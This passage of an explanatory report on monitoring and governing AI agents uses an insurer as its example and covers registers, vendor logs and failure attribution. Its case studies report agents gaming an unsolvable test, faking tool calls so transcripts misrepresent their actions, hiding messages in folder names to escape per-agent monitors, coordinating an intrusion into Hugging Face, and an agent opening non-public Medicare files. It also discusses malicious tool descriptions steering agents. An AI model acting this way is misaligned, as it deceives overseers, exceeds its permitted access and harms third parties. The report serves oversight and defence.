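If two agents and an overnight program share the login `claims-service`, the payment ledger can't show which of them sent £1,840 to the wrong account. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents never use shared credentials or their principal's own login. In Baron's survey, 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The summary overstates the problem by describing the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, since some may have been able to do so fairly well.

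Even if an agent has its own login, the log may not show which of its users made a request. Suppose 40 claims handlers use the document reader, and one asks it to open a neighbour's medical claim. If the log lists only the document reader, the insurer can tell which agent opened the file but not who asked it to. The register can list only an agent's usual principal, so the record of each task has to include the principal for that task.

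Sub-agents can also outlive the agent that started them. The coordinator might start a helper to wait for a plumber's invoice. If an engineer then shuts the coordinator down, the helper may keep running, with the same permissions and nobody watching it. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down its sub-agents. In case that fails, they suggest a time limit on each agent and a cap on how many can run at once.

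Agents can remain in place after they are no longer needed, for example when their owner changes jobs. Only 21% of the 418 respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents. An end date in the register helps only if the agent's credentials also expire on that date.

### Coverage and its unknown denominator

Coverage of agents is the share of an organisation's agents whose records reach the monitoring system:

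coverage = monitored agents / all agents that exist

The insurer can count the agents it monitors but not all the agents that exist, because it hasn't found some of them. Suppose it monitors 135 agents and has 150 on its register. Its dashboard might show 90% coverage, but the true figure is 75% if 180 agents exist and 45% if 300 exist. The 90% should be labelled "share of known agents".

The insurer also has to decide what counts as one agent. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. One coding tool on 50 employees' laptops would therefore count as 50 agents, while another register might list it once. Such differences may partly explain why published averages disagree. Techzine reports a survey average of 12 agents at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, whereas Jitterbit's *The State of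 Agentic AI & Automation*, based on more than 1,500 enterprise IT decision-makers, gives an average of 28.

Counting actions instead of agents can avoid the problem of an unknown total. If the insurer compares its payment ledger with its spans each day and matches 4,900 of 5,000 automated payments, its coverage of automated payments is 98%. Few other actions have such a complete independent record.

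### Estimating how many agents nobody has found

An organisation can estimate how many agents it has the way biologists estimate animal populations, by taking two separate samples and counting how many appear in both. Suppose one team searches identity records and finds 120 agents. A second team, without seeing the first list, searches devices and finds 90. If 60 agents are on both lists, the teams have found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents.

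Of the second team's 90 agents, the first team had found 60, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all agents, its 120 are two-thirds of 180:

estimated total = (120 × 90) / 60 = 180

About 30 agents therefore remain unseen. Chance variation alone gives a range of roughly 160 to 200.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an agent found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both searches tend to find the same easy cases, because a packaged product like Claude Code leaves evidence almost everywhere and a home-made script leaves very little. The table shows how a much larger population of agents could therefore produce the same three counts.

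| | Exist | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged agents | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Home-made agents | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 90 | 60 |

The formula still gives 180 agents, but there are 300. Of the 150 that neither team found, 144 are home-made. Both teams found many of the same packaged agents, which makes their searches look more thorough than they are.

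Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answers here, 100 and 200. But the estimate for home-made agents is based on only four matches, and with two matches it would be 400. The method also can't count agents that neither search could find, such as those on personal accounts at home.

Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If 10 of the 60 shared agents have different names on the two lists and nobody notices, the estimate rises to (120 × 90) / 50 = 216. The insurer should check for duplicates first, then treat the result as a likely minimum.

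### How complete are real inventories?

Three surveys address questions close to this one. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two, reported in *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) and *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026). The third is the IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | 21% keep a real-time registry or inventory of agents; 32% keep one that is not real-time | Strata Identity |
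| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT did not know about | Token Security |
| IBM Institute for Business Value, late 2025 to early 2026 | 1,006 senior executives | 18% maintain an inventory of their AI | IBM, with the Dubai Future Foundation |

Strata, Token and IBM all sell products that address the problem, and Strata and Token helped write their questionnaires. The published methods don't mention random sampling, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

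The wording also limits what the results mean. A registry can update in real time and still omit half the agents. *AI in motion* calls the inventory "complete" in one place and "current" in another, and the inventory covers all AI systems, not only agents. The 82% figure depends partly on how hard companies looked, since a company that never searches won't discover any unknown agents. The press release's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but these companies had already discovered the agents in question.

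In the January survey, 68% of respondents reported high visibility into their agents and 82% had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, so at least 50% must have done both. Respondents' confidence is therefore weak evidence that a register is complete.

### One platform's register or a cross-platform one?

A register that belongs to the platform where people create agents can give each agent an identity at the start and apply the company's access rules from then on. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a company directory that links agents to access policies. Microsoft also requires developers to build observability into agents for Agent 365, whose records feed its Defender security product.

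Dataiku, which sells data and AI software, argues that most platforms show only the agents built on them, so nobody can compare risks and costs across the company. Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* describes the company's cross-platform product, which scans Dataiku's own services and those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, Databricks and Snowflake, and lists the agents it finds in a single inventory. For the highest-risk agents, the product also records certification, named risks and scheduled repeat tests.

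Dataiku claims in its announcement that the product finds every agent, whichever platform it was built on. But the method described relies on connections to those platforms and on OpenTelemetry data from custom systems, so it would miss the claims handler's email agent if that ran on her laptop and sent no telemetry. Dataiku also presents itself as neutral between platforms, although it has its own. It differs less from Microsoft than this suggests, since Microsoft's Agent 365 accepts agents from other companies' systems.

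A company that builds nearly all its agents on one platform can reasonably start with that platform's register. A company that uses several platforms needs a combined list, which it can either buy as a product or maintain itself. Both companies still need the other searches to find agents outside those platforms.

A buyer can test any of these products by planting harmless agents. The insurer might create ten on supported platforms and ten as scripts on laptops, and see which ones the product finds. If it finds nine of the platform agents and one of the scripts, the insurer can see from the separate rates of 90% and 10% that it needs another way to find scripts on laptops. The combined rate of 50% is not much use, because the insurer's real agents are unlikely to be split evenly between platforms and laptops.

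## What can it see of agents that other companies run?

The insurer can list the vendor's fraud checker in its register, but its trace of the burst-pipe claim has only one entry for that agent, span 6. This entry shows that the insurer sent a request, waited eight seconds and received a score. It doesn't show which model the vendor used, whether a second agent did part of the work, or whether the vendor kept a copy of the claim.

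### Five arrangements

The insurer may deal with other companies' AI in five ways. Its own agents send prompts to a model provider through an interface. Its claims software has a built-in assistant from the supplier. The fraud checker runs on the vendor's machines. The document reader might call an outside tool server, such as one that looks up typical repair prices. And a customer might use her own agent to file a claim.

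What vendors supply varies by product and subscription, so the third column lists possibilities.

| Arrangement | What the insurer can record | What the other company may supply | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached through an interface | Full prompts and replies, tool calls, token counts | Usage and billing records, the model's version | Some or all of the reasoning; changes behind an unchanged model name; use of any text the provider keeps |
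| Agent embedded in purchased software | Changes to its own data, logins, permissions granted | An audit log of users, times and files, sometimes with the text | The supplier's instructions to the model; sub-agents; model changes; onward data use |
| Agent hosted by a vendor | The request, the answer, the time between them | A history of runs, perhaps with a trace or reasons | Prompts, reasoning, tools and sub-agents; model changes; subcontractors that receive the data |
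| Outside tool server | The call, its inputs, the response, the tool's published description | Signed releases, a list of changes | The code that ran; any model or agent behind the tool; copies of the inputs |
| Customer's or supplier's agent | Messages, login, network address, the resulting transaction | The agent's identity and principal; signed records if both sides agree to keep them | Its instructions, reasoning, model and sub-agents; what it does with the reply; often, whether it is an agent at all |

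The insurer can see the most when it rents only the model, because its own software writes the prompts and carries out the tool calls. An agent embedded in another company's software is harder to follow, even though it works on the insurer's data. If that agent changes a claim's status from "open" to "refused", the claims database records the change, but the insurer may have no record of the instructions that led to it.

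An organisation that uses a hosted agent can ask the vendor to return its own job number with each result. If the fraud checker returns this number with each score, the insurer can store it in span 6. If the customer disputes the decision, the vendor can then use the number to find the right run instead of searching by time and guessing.

Whoever edits a tool's description on a tool server can influence the insurer's agent without any change at the insurer, because the agent's model reads the description before deciding how to use the tool. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which malicious descriptions on live tool servers were highly effective against agents. They recommend that publishers sign their releases and that agents treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted. The insurer could also store a fingerprint of the description with every call and raise an alert when it changes, though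 this wouldn't detect a change to the tool's code that left the description the same.

Customers' agents are the least settled case. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in insurance, finance and online retail, and report that consumer agents are starting to use services built for people. Payment firms have begun to label these agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the card issuer see that an agent made the purchase. An agent that types a card number into an ordinary web form has no such label.

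### Reading a vendor's audit log

Many business software vendors offer an audit log that customers can search or download. Before relying on one, a buyer needs to know which fields it contains, how long entries take to appear, how long the vendor keeps them and which activity it leaves out.

Microsoft's log for Copilot, its AI assistant, shows why it matters which fields a vendor records. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the log recorded who used the assistant, when, in which program and which files it drew on. It left out the text of the question and the answer, which customers had to retrieve through a separate tool. An investigator could learn from the log that Copilot had opened a medical file for a claims handler, but not what the handler had asked. Microsoft kept the entries for 180 days by default. Vendors often revise such terms, which can also differ by subscription,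 so customers need to check the current documentation for their own plan.

Exclusions are the easiest thing to miss, because a log doesn't show which events it leaves out. It may cover the web version of a product but not the desktop one, or successful actions but not refused ones. The insurer can check by having a tester carry out 20 known actions, including a refused file request, a deleted conversation and a task that starts a sub-agent. If 14 appear in the log, the tester knows which six are missing and can measure the delay for the rest by comparing when each action was carried out with when it appeared. The test is worth repeating after each major release.

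### Why vendors share so little

Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops raised the same difficulty. One said of outside providers' applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data", and doubted whether anyone could judge how trustworthy the applications were. Another said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure that somebody could monitor new features before they went live. Rao and colleagues took these remarks from notes and don't report how many participants shared them, so the remarks don't show how common the problem is.

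Model developers have a similar problem. Rao and colleagues quote research on developers' transparency, which found that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a customer monitors that use and reports it to them. The company that developed the fraud checker's model may not know that the model is being used to score insurance claims.

Some of the obstacles are legal. Rao and colleagues quote two researchers, Pratt and Tanjaya, who point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't lawfully share without consent. A company's privacy promises to its business customers may also prevent sharing. Suppose the fraud checker compares the burst-pipe claim with claims at three other insurers. A complete trace of that run would include data about those insurers' customers, so the vendor has good reason to withhold it, but could still share the times, the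 model version, the number of sub-agents and the categories of data consulted. That would answer many of the insurer's questions.

A company's commercial reasons for withholding information are hard to separate from its legal ones. Workshop participants noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. If a company cites privacy, the customer can ask for the same record with the personal data removed. If the company still refuses, it probably has another reason.

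### Three tiers of governance

In a report for the Australian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into tiers by the least amount of governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Example at the insurer | Who can impose rules | What the insurer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The coordinator, document reader and payment agent | The insurer | Every agent's records, where it has instrumented them |
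| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | A repair firm's agent agrees prices with the insurer's agent under a standing contract | Each firm over its own agents; the agreement over what passes between them | Its own records, plus whatever the agreement obliges the repair firm to share |
| Open environments: no authority covers all the agents | An unknown agent files a claim through the public website | The insurer over its own agents; nobody over the rest | Its own records and the other agent's visible behaviour |

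Under singular governance, the insurer can add a missing field to its logs, change an agent's permissions or shut everything down without asking anyone. In a footnote, Reid and colleagues extend this tier to agents that a vendor runs, because they see the vendor and its customer as jointly deploying one agent. This is a reasonable description of the customer's authority when the customer sets the agent's task and can withdraw its access. But it overstates how much the customer can monitor, because the customer may see only the agent's inputs and outputs.

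Under federated governance, no company can act alone. The repair firm has its own logs, identity system and monitoring, which aren't connected to the insurer's by default. If the two agents agree on £2,300 for a new ceiling and the firm later bills £3,200, each company may hold a record that supports its own version. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system, a common log that neither side can alter unnoticed, and a signature from each company on the records of its own agents. Signing commits a company to its account, so the repair firm couldn't later produce a different account without contradicting itself, though a signature doesn't prove that the action took place.

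In an open environment, the insurer may not know whose agents it is dealing with, or how many parties are behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Fifty claims from 50 agents could therefore come from one person. Voluntary identity standards would help, but they cover only the agents whose operators adopt them. The insurer can still control which tools its own agents can use, how fast they can act, and what they will accept from strangers.

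Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to deploy its agents there. They also warn that a service built for human customers gains an outside agent as soon as one customer uses one. The insurer may believe that its claims form falls under singular governance when outside agents are already filling it in. Customers who log in and accept terms of use belong to the federated tier, provided the insurer can rely on them to keep to those terms.

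### Salesloft Drift: misuse of a trusted connection

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of these companies let it read and update customer records in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. In August 2025, an intruder used Drift's connections to copy data from hundreds of them. Google's threat-intelligence team and Cloudflare, an internet services company whose data was copied, published accounts of the breach.

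| Date in 2025 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder copied data from customers' Salesforce accounts | Apparently no customer |
| 20 August | Salesloft, which owns Drift, and Salesforce cut off Drift's access | The two vendors |
| 23 August | The vendors warned Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google published its account | The public |
| 28 August | Google warned that Drift's connections to other products were also at risk | Customers who had thought themselves unaffected |
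| 2 September | Cloudflare announced that the intruder had copied text from its support cases | Cloudflare's own customers |

The copying at Cloudflare began on 12 August, 11 days before the warning. Cloudflare's customers, many of whom had probably never dealt with Salesloft, waited another ten days for theirs. A company's data can pass through an agent that belongs to its supplier's supplier, and that agent won't be on the company's register.

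The chat agent didn't misbehave, so a dashboard of Drift's conversations would have looked normal. The useful evidence was in the Salesforce logs, where the copying appeared under a connection that the customers had approved. A customer could have set an alert for when that connection read far more records than usual. If Drift normally read 500 records a day and then read 200,000, the alert would have gone off without any help from Salesloft. An intruder who copied slowly might have avoided triggering it.

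### Medicare: a stranger's agent

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no part in the task. Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) covers the public announcement. Times are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

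| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent opened the files | No person, as far as the published record shows |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the incident after reviewing old runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emailed an address that the agency keeps for security tips from the public | Nobody new, because the email went unnoticed |
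| 11 September, 2.12pm | Security staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline at 6pm | More of the agency's executives; the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefed the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
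| 19 September | The minister's team told the prime minister's office | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach | The public |

The agency heard nothing about the incident for 83 days. OpenAI apparently hadn't documented it for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days without telling the agency. The date of discovery is slightly uncertain because TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* gives both mid-August and July. If July is correct, OpenAI knew for more than 29 days. After OpenAI's email arrived, the agency needed more than five days to take the portal offline.

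OpenAI ran the agent and held the records of its runs, yet it found the incident only through a later review of billions of runs. In October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases. It had notified more than 100 organisations. A vendor that keeps every record may still not know what its agents have done, so a customer should ask whether records exist, who examines them and how often.

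The agency did not detect the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

OpenAI reported that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. On 18 September, 91 days after the access, Services Australia's staff were still checking logs to confirm that the agent had done only what the email described. An organisation that deletes its web logs after 90 days would have had none left to check by then and would have had to rely on the vendor's account.

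OpenAI apologised and planned an Australian task force to prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned to notify people even with partial information.

### What a contract can add

Where the organisation has a contract with the other company, it can ask for some of the missing information in advance.

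| Term | What to ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | Named fields, a maximum delay, a retention period, export to the customer's own storage | The vendor can't supply what it never recorded, and may have to remove other people's data |
| Notice of model changes | Warning before a new model, new instructions, new tools or a new subcontractor, with time to retest | The vendor's own model provider may give it no warning |
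| Incident notice | A deadline, a list of reportable events, a named contact | The deadline usually runs from discovery |
| Audit rights | Inspection of records, or an independent auditor's report, covering subcontractors too | An audit samples a past period; shared systems hold other customers' data |
| Limits on data use | No training on the data, a list of recipients, deletion dates | Breaches are hard to detect from outside |

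On the Medicare dates, an incident clause requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery might save 26 days. If the vendor discovered an incident on 12 August, the customer would hear by 15 August instead of 10 September. But 57 days would already have passed since 19 June. To shorten that part of the delay, the contract has to require the vendor to search its records at fixed intervals, such as weekly.

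The clause also has to define an incident. The industry has no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. One participant in NIST's workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. For the fraud checker, reportable events might include any use of claim data outside the scoring task, any contact with a system not on an agreed list, and any period when the vendor's monitoring was off. The contract should also name a contact who is on duty at all hours, since OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

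The insurer can partly check for itself whether the vendor gives notice of model changes. It could send the same 200 settled claims to the fraud checker every week and count how many scores cross the threshold for a manual review. If the count is usually about four but rises to 24 one week, something has probably changed, and the insurer can ask the vendor what. The test would miss a change that affects only kinds of claim not included in the 200.

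To check for misuse of the data it shares, the insurer can add a few invented customers to the records, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would be strong evidence that somebody had passed the data on. Most misuse doesn't involve writing to the customer, so a lack of messages would be only weak evidence that the data hadn't been misused.

Contracts between companies whose agents deal with each other need further terms, because neither side can undo a completed transaction alone. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who cuts a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A dashboard could show the mistake within minutes, but the seller would already hold a binding order. A cancellation period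 gives the buyer time to act on the alert, and an agreed dispute procedure determines which company's record to rely on.

Small customers may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large vendor, and no customer can negotiate with the owner of an unknown agent. In those cases, the organisation depends on its own logs and access controls, and on whatever the law requires of the vendor or owner. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. A legal deadline that started when the incident was discovered would have the same gap as the 72-hour clause.

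## What is lost from view when agents work together?

Even if every vendor shared its logs and the insurer had a complete record of each agent, it might be unable to explain a wrong payment, because some errors arise in what agents pass to one another. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the insurer's four agents make 6 pairs, 10 agents make 45, and 100 make 4,950. Somebody has to know which of these pairs exchange anything, though most may never do so.

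Wang and colleagues treat communication between agents as a separate category of logging, alongside whole runs and individual calls. A system can record every model and tool call and still omit the message that led one agent to act on another's mistake.

### When the trail breaks

A trace follows a task from agent to agent only if every handoff includes the trace identifier. If each handoff includes it 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 60% of ten-handoff chains (0.95¹⁰) will keep the identifier throughout. To raise that to 95% of chains, each handoff would have to include it about 99.5% of the time.

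When a trace breaks at a handoff, the receiving agent's software finds no identifier and starts a new trace. The dashboard shows no error and counts one task as two. If each task has ten handoffs and 5% of handoffs lose the identifier, each task produces half an extra trace on average. The dashboard would then show 10,000 tasks as about 15,000, and the average cost of a task would look a third lower than it is.

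Losses tend to cluster. If one outdated library always drops the identifier, the trace of every task that passes through it breaks, while other traces stay whole. The insurer can look for such breaks by counting the traces that begin with the payment agent. Customers never contact that agent directly, so any trace that starts there is missing its beginning.

### When the record is complete but the mistake is hard to find

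Suppose a customer's policy has an excess of £250, which is the part of any claim that she pays herself. The document reader records it as £25, the coordinator subtracts £25 from the claim, and the payment agent sends £225 too much. Every step after the misreading is correct given its input. An engineer tracing the error back from the payment has to check steps that all look fine, and a long run can contain hundreds of them.

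Researchers call the automated version of this search failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines its target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies that step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies a step by the right agent. If a method attributed a failure to the document reader fetching the wrong file, but the reader's actual error was at another step, the method would score on agent accuracy but not on step accuracy.

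*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set the standard test. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, leading reasoning models at the time, also fell short of practical use.

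Newer papers report better results on the same dataset. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, and a smaller model then scores how anomalous the step is within the run. It reports higher accuracy than methods that ask a language model for a verdict, at lower cost and with less delay. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from step to step, and reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compared. Step accuracy was still much lower than agent accuracy for every method. On some longer runs, the new method was also worse at identifying the agent, perhaps because it looks for patterns in how errors spread and misses failures that don't fit them.

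A suggested step that is wrong but close to the mistake can still save time. If it is within two steps, the engineer has to read five steps instead of the whole run. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured these distances using a small language model. In the "algorithm-generated" part of Who&When, most suggestions were within five steps of the mistake. In the harder "hand-crafted" part, many were more than 30 steps away, which would send an engineer to the wrong part of the run.

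These tests are also easier than the insurer's problem in that every run in them is known to have failed. For example, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tests failure attribution on 184 failed runs, each with one labelled decisive step. The insurer handles 5,000 claims a day and doesn't know which went wrong. An attribution tool becomes useful only after a complaint, a reconciliation or a monitor has flagged a claim.

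Some research classifies failures as well as locating them. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, summarise two such projects. TRAIL studies structured traces, the kind of record that a dashboard already holds, to locate problems in them. MAST groups the failures of multi-agent systems into three classes, which might look like this at the insurer:

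| MAST class | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody told the document reader to report the excess |
| Misalignment between agents | The document reader reports a monthly premium and the coordinator treats it as yearly |
| Verification | No agent compares the payment with the policy before the money goes out |

Classes of failure are useful for planning. If most of a month's wrong payments come from verification failures, adding one check before payment may help more than searching for the decisive step in each claim.

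### When no single step caused the harm

Suppose a claim arrives without a repair invoice. The document reader marks it "incomplete" and forwards it, because its instructions leave missing documents to the fraud checker. The fraud checker scores only the documents it receives and returns a low risk score. The coordinator approves any claim with a low score. All three agents have followed their instructions, but the insurer has paid for a repair that may never have happened.

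There is no earliest error to find here, but a tool that must name a step will name one anyway. It might pick the document reader because that agent acted first, even though a different rule for any of the three agents would have prevented the payment. Benchmarks that label every failure with one decisive step can't show how a tool handles a case like this.

Reading the three sets of instructions together provides the explanation. Each agent may have a named owner on the register, but nobody is responsible for the gap between them unless the insurer also names an owner for the whole claims process. If the vendor wrote the fraud checker's instructions, the insurer may need the vendor's help to close the gap.

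### How an invented contact spreads through a shared file

Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. Suppose one of the insurer's agents compiles a contact list of emergency plumbers. It finds two through a search and invents a third, with a plausible name and email address, then saves all three in a shared file. The next day, the coordinator sends a claimant's home address to the invented firm. Another agent copies the list into its own notes under the heading "approved contacts". If yet another agent checks the list against those notes, the two will match only because one was copied from the other.

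Requests between agents carry a trace identifier, but ordinary files don't. When one agent saves a file and another reads it later, the save and the read belong to separate traces, which may be weeks apart. If both succeed, neither trace would stand out on a dashboard.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Each version of the file, with the span that wrote it | Which run added the third plumber |
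| The search results from that run | The third plumber appears in none of them |
| A source beside each entry | The third entry has no source, or a false one |
| Every later read and copy of the file | Which agents and claimants relied on the entry, and that the "approved" list is a copy |
| Delivery failures from the mail system | The address may not exist |

Provenance is the record of where data came from and how it changed. With the search results and the file's versions, software could look for each new email address in everything the agent had read before saving the file, and flag any address it didn't find. This check works only if the insurer keeps the text of tool results, and it would miss a real address listed under the wrong firm.

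### OpenAI and Hugging Face: 1,200 agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, intending to keep them isolated from one another. The non-profit METR investigated the agents' behaviour with help from another research organisation, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

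The agents wrote their messages as the names of folders in an internal store of software packages. An agent could create a folder there with only the minimal permissions it needed to install packages. A monitor that examined one agent at a time and didn't read the folder names could easily have mistaken the messages for ordinary use of the store.

An agent's own record also shows little about why it acted. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them to others. METR randomly sampled 30 agents' runs and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. An investigator reading one of those nine transcripts can see the assignment arrive, but has to read other agents' transcripts to learn where it came from.

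Comparing many runs revealed a cause that would be hard to see in any single run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on these tasks had looked for other ways to get a passing score.

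OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported unusual network scanning, and staff traced it to the test and to an earlier message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the package store unavailable, and staff found that someone had gained administrator-level access | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
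| 8 July | Agents started a new board | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

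Some staff knew about a board two weeks before the attack, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board or its significance in early July. It also says its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own claim, made after it had studied the incident in detail.

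### What it took to reconstruct the incident

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and many contained millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. This works out to about $300 per transcript, excluding wages and the cost of OpenAI's own investigation. METR published its report on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents.

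The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, was too small. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's location. These included the start and end times of each run but not the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those and check their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

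To find out how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but most transcripts had small gaps, so they had records of only a little over 90% of it. Any organisation can run the same test on its own agents by sampling the messages they received and looking for the senders' matching records.

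Some records were also false. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out others that were better hidden.

Three people could not read all this, so AI agents did much of the analysis. They wrote more than a thousand pages that were often hard to understand. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to accept the reasoning of the agents they were studying. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

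*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the investigators could not query the main model involved or retrieve infrastructure data themselves. A company investigating its own agents should have better access, but it may not have the $400,000 of free credits that the investigators had.

### Why the message counts differ

Published accounts of the incident give several very different totals, mainly because they count different things.

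| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About 20 million | Every file and folder in the part of the package store that held the main board |
| About 1.2 million | Entries that began with the letters agents used to mark their messages, most of them fragments of files |
| About 63,000 | Separate messages that METR identified |
| About 6,000 | Files that METR identified, each made up of hundreds or thousands of entries |
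| Over 70,000 | Messages and files together, including METR's estimate for the entries it could not classify |
| About 17,600 | Agent actions that Hugging Face recovered |

METR identified about 69,000 messages and files. It estimates that the unclassified entries contain a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, which takes the total past 70,000. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes this as more than 70,000 messages among "thousands" of agents, but METR's total includes files, and METR puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

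The last figure comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) and covers 9 to 13 July. It is a count of actions, so it can't be used to check the number of messages.

A dashboard panel headed "messages between agents" could have the same problem. It might have shown 1.2 million or 63,000 for the same days, depending on whether it counted entries or complete messages.

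### Recording what passes between agents

A structured handoff is a form with fixed fields, used instead of free text. When the document reader passes on a claim, the form might require the amount, the excess, the source document for each figure, and any checks not yet done. Software can reject a form with an empty field. In the case of the missing invoice, the form would have included "invoice: not seen", and a simple rule could have stopped the payment. The form alone wouldn't have exposed the misread excess, because "£25" is a valid entry, but it would have shown a reviewer which page to check.

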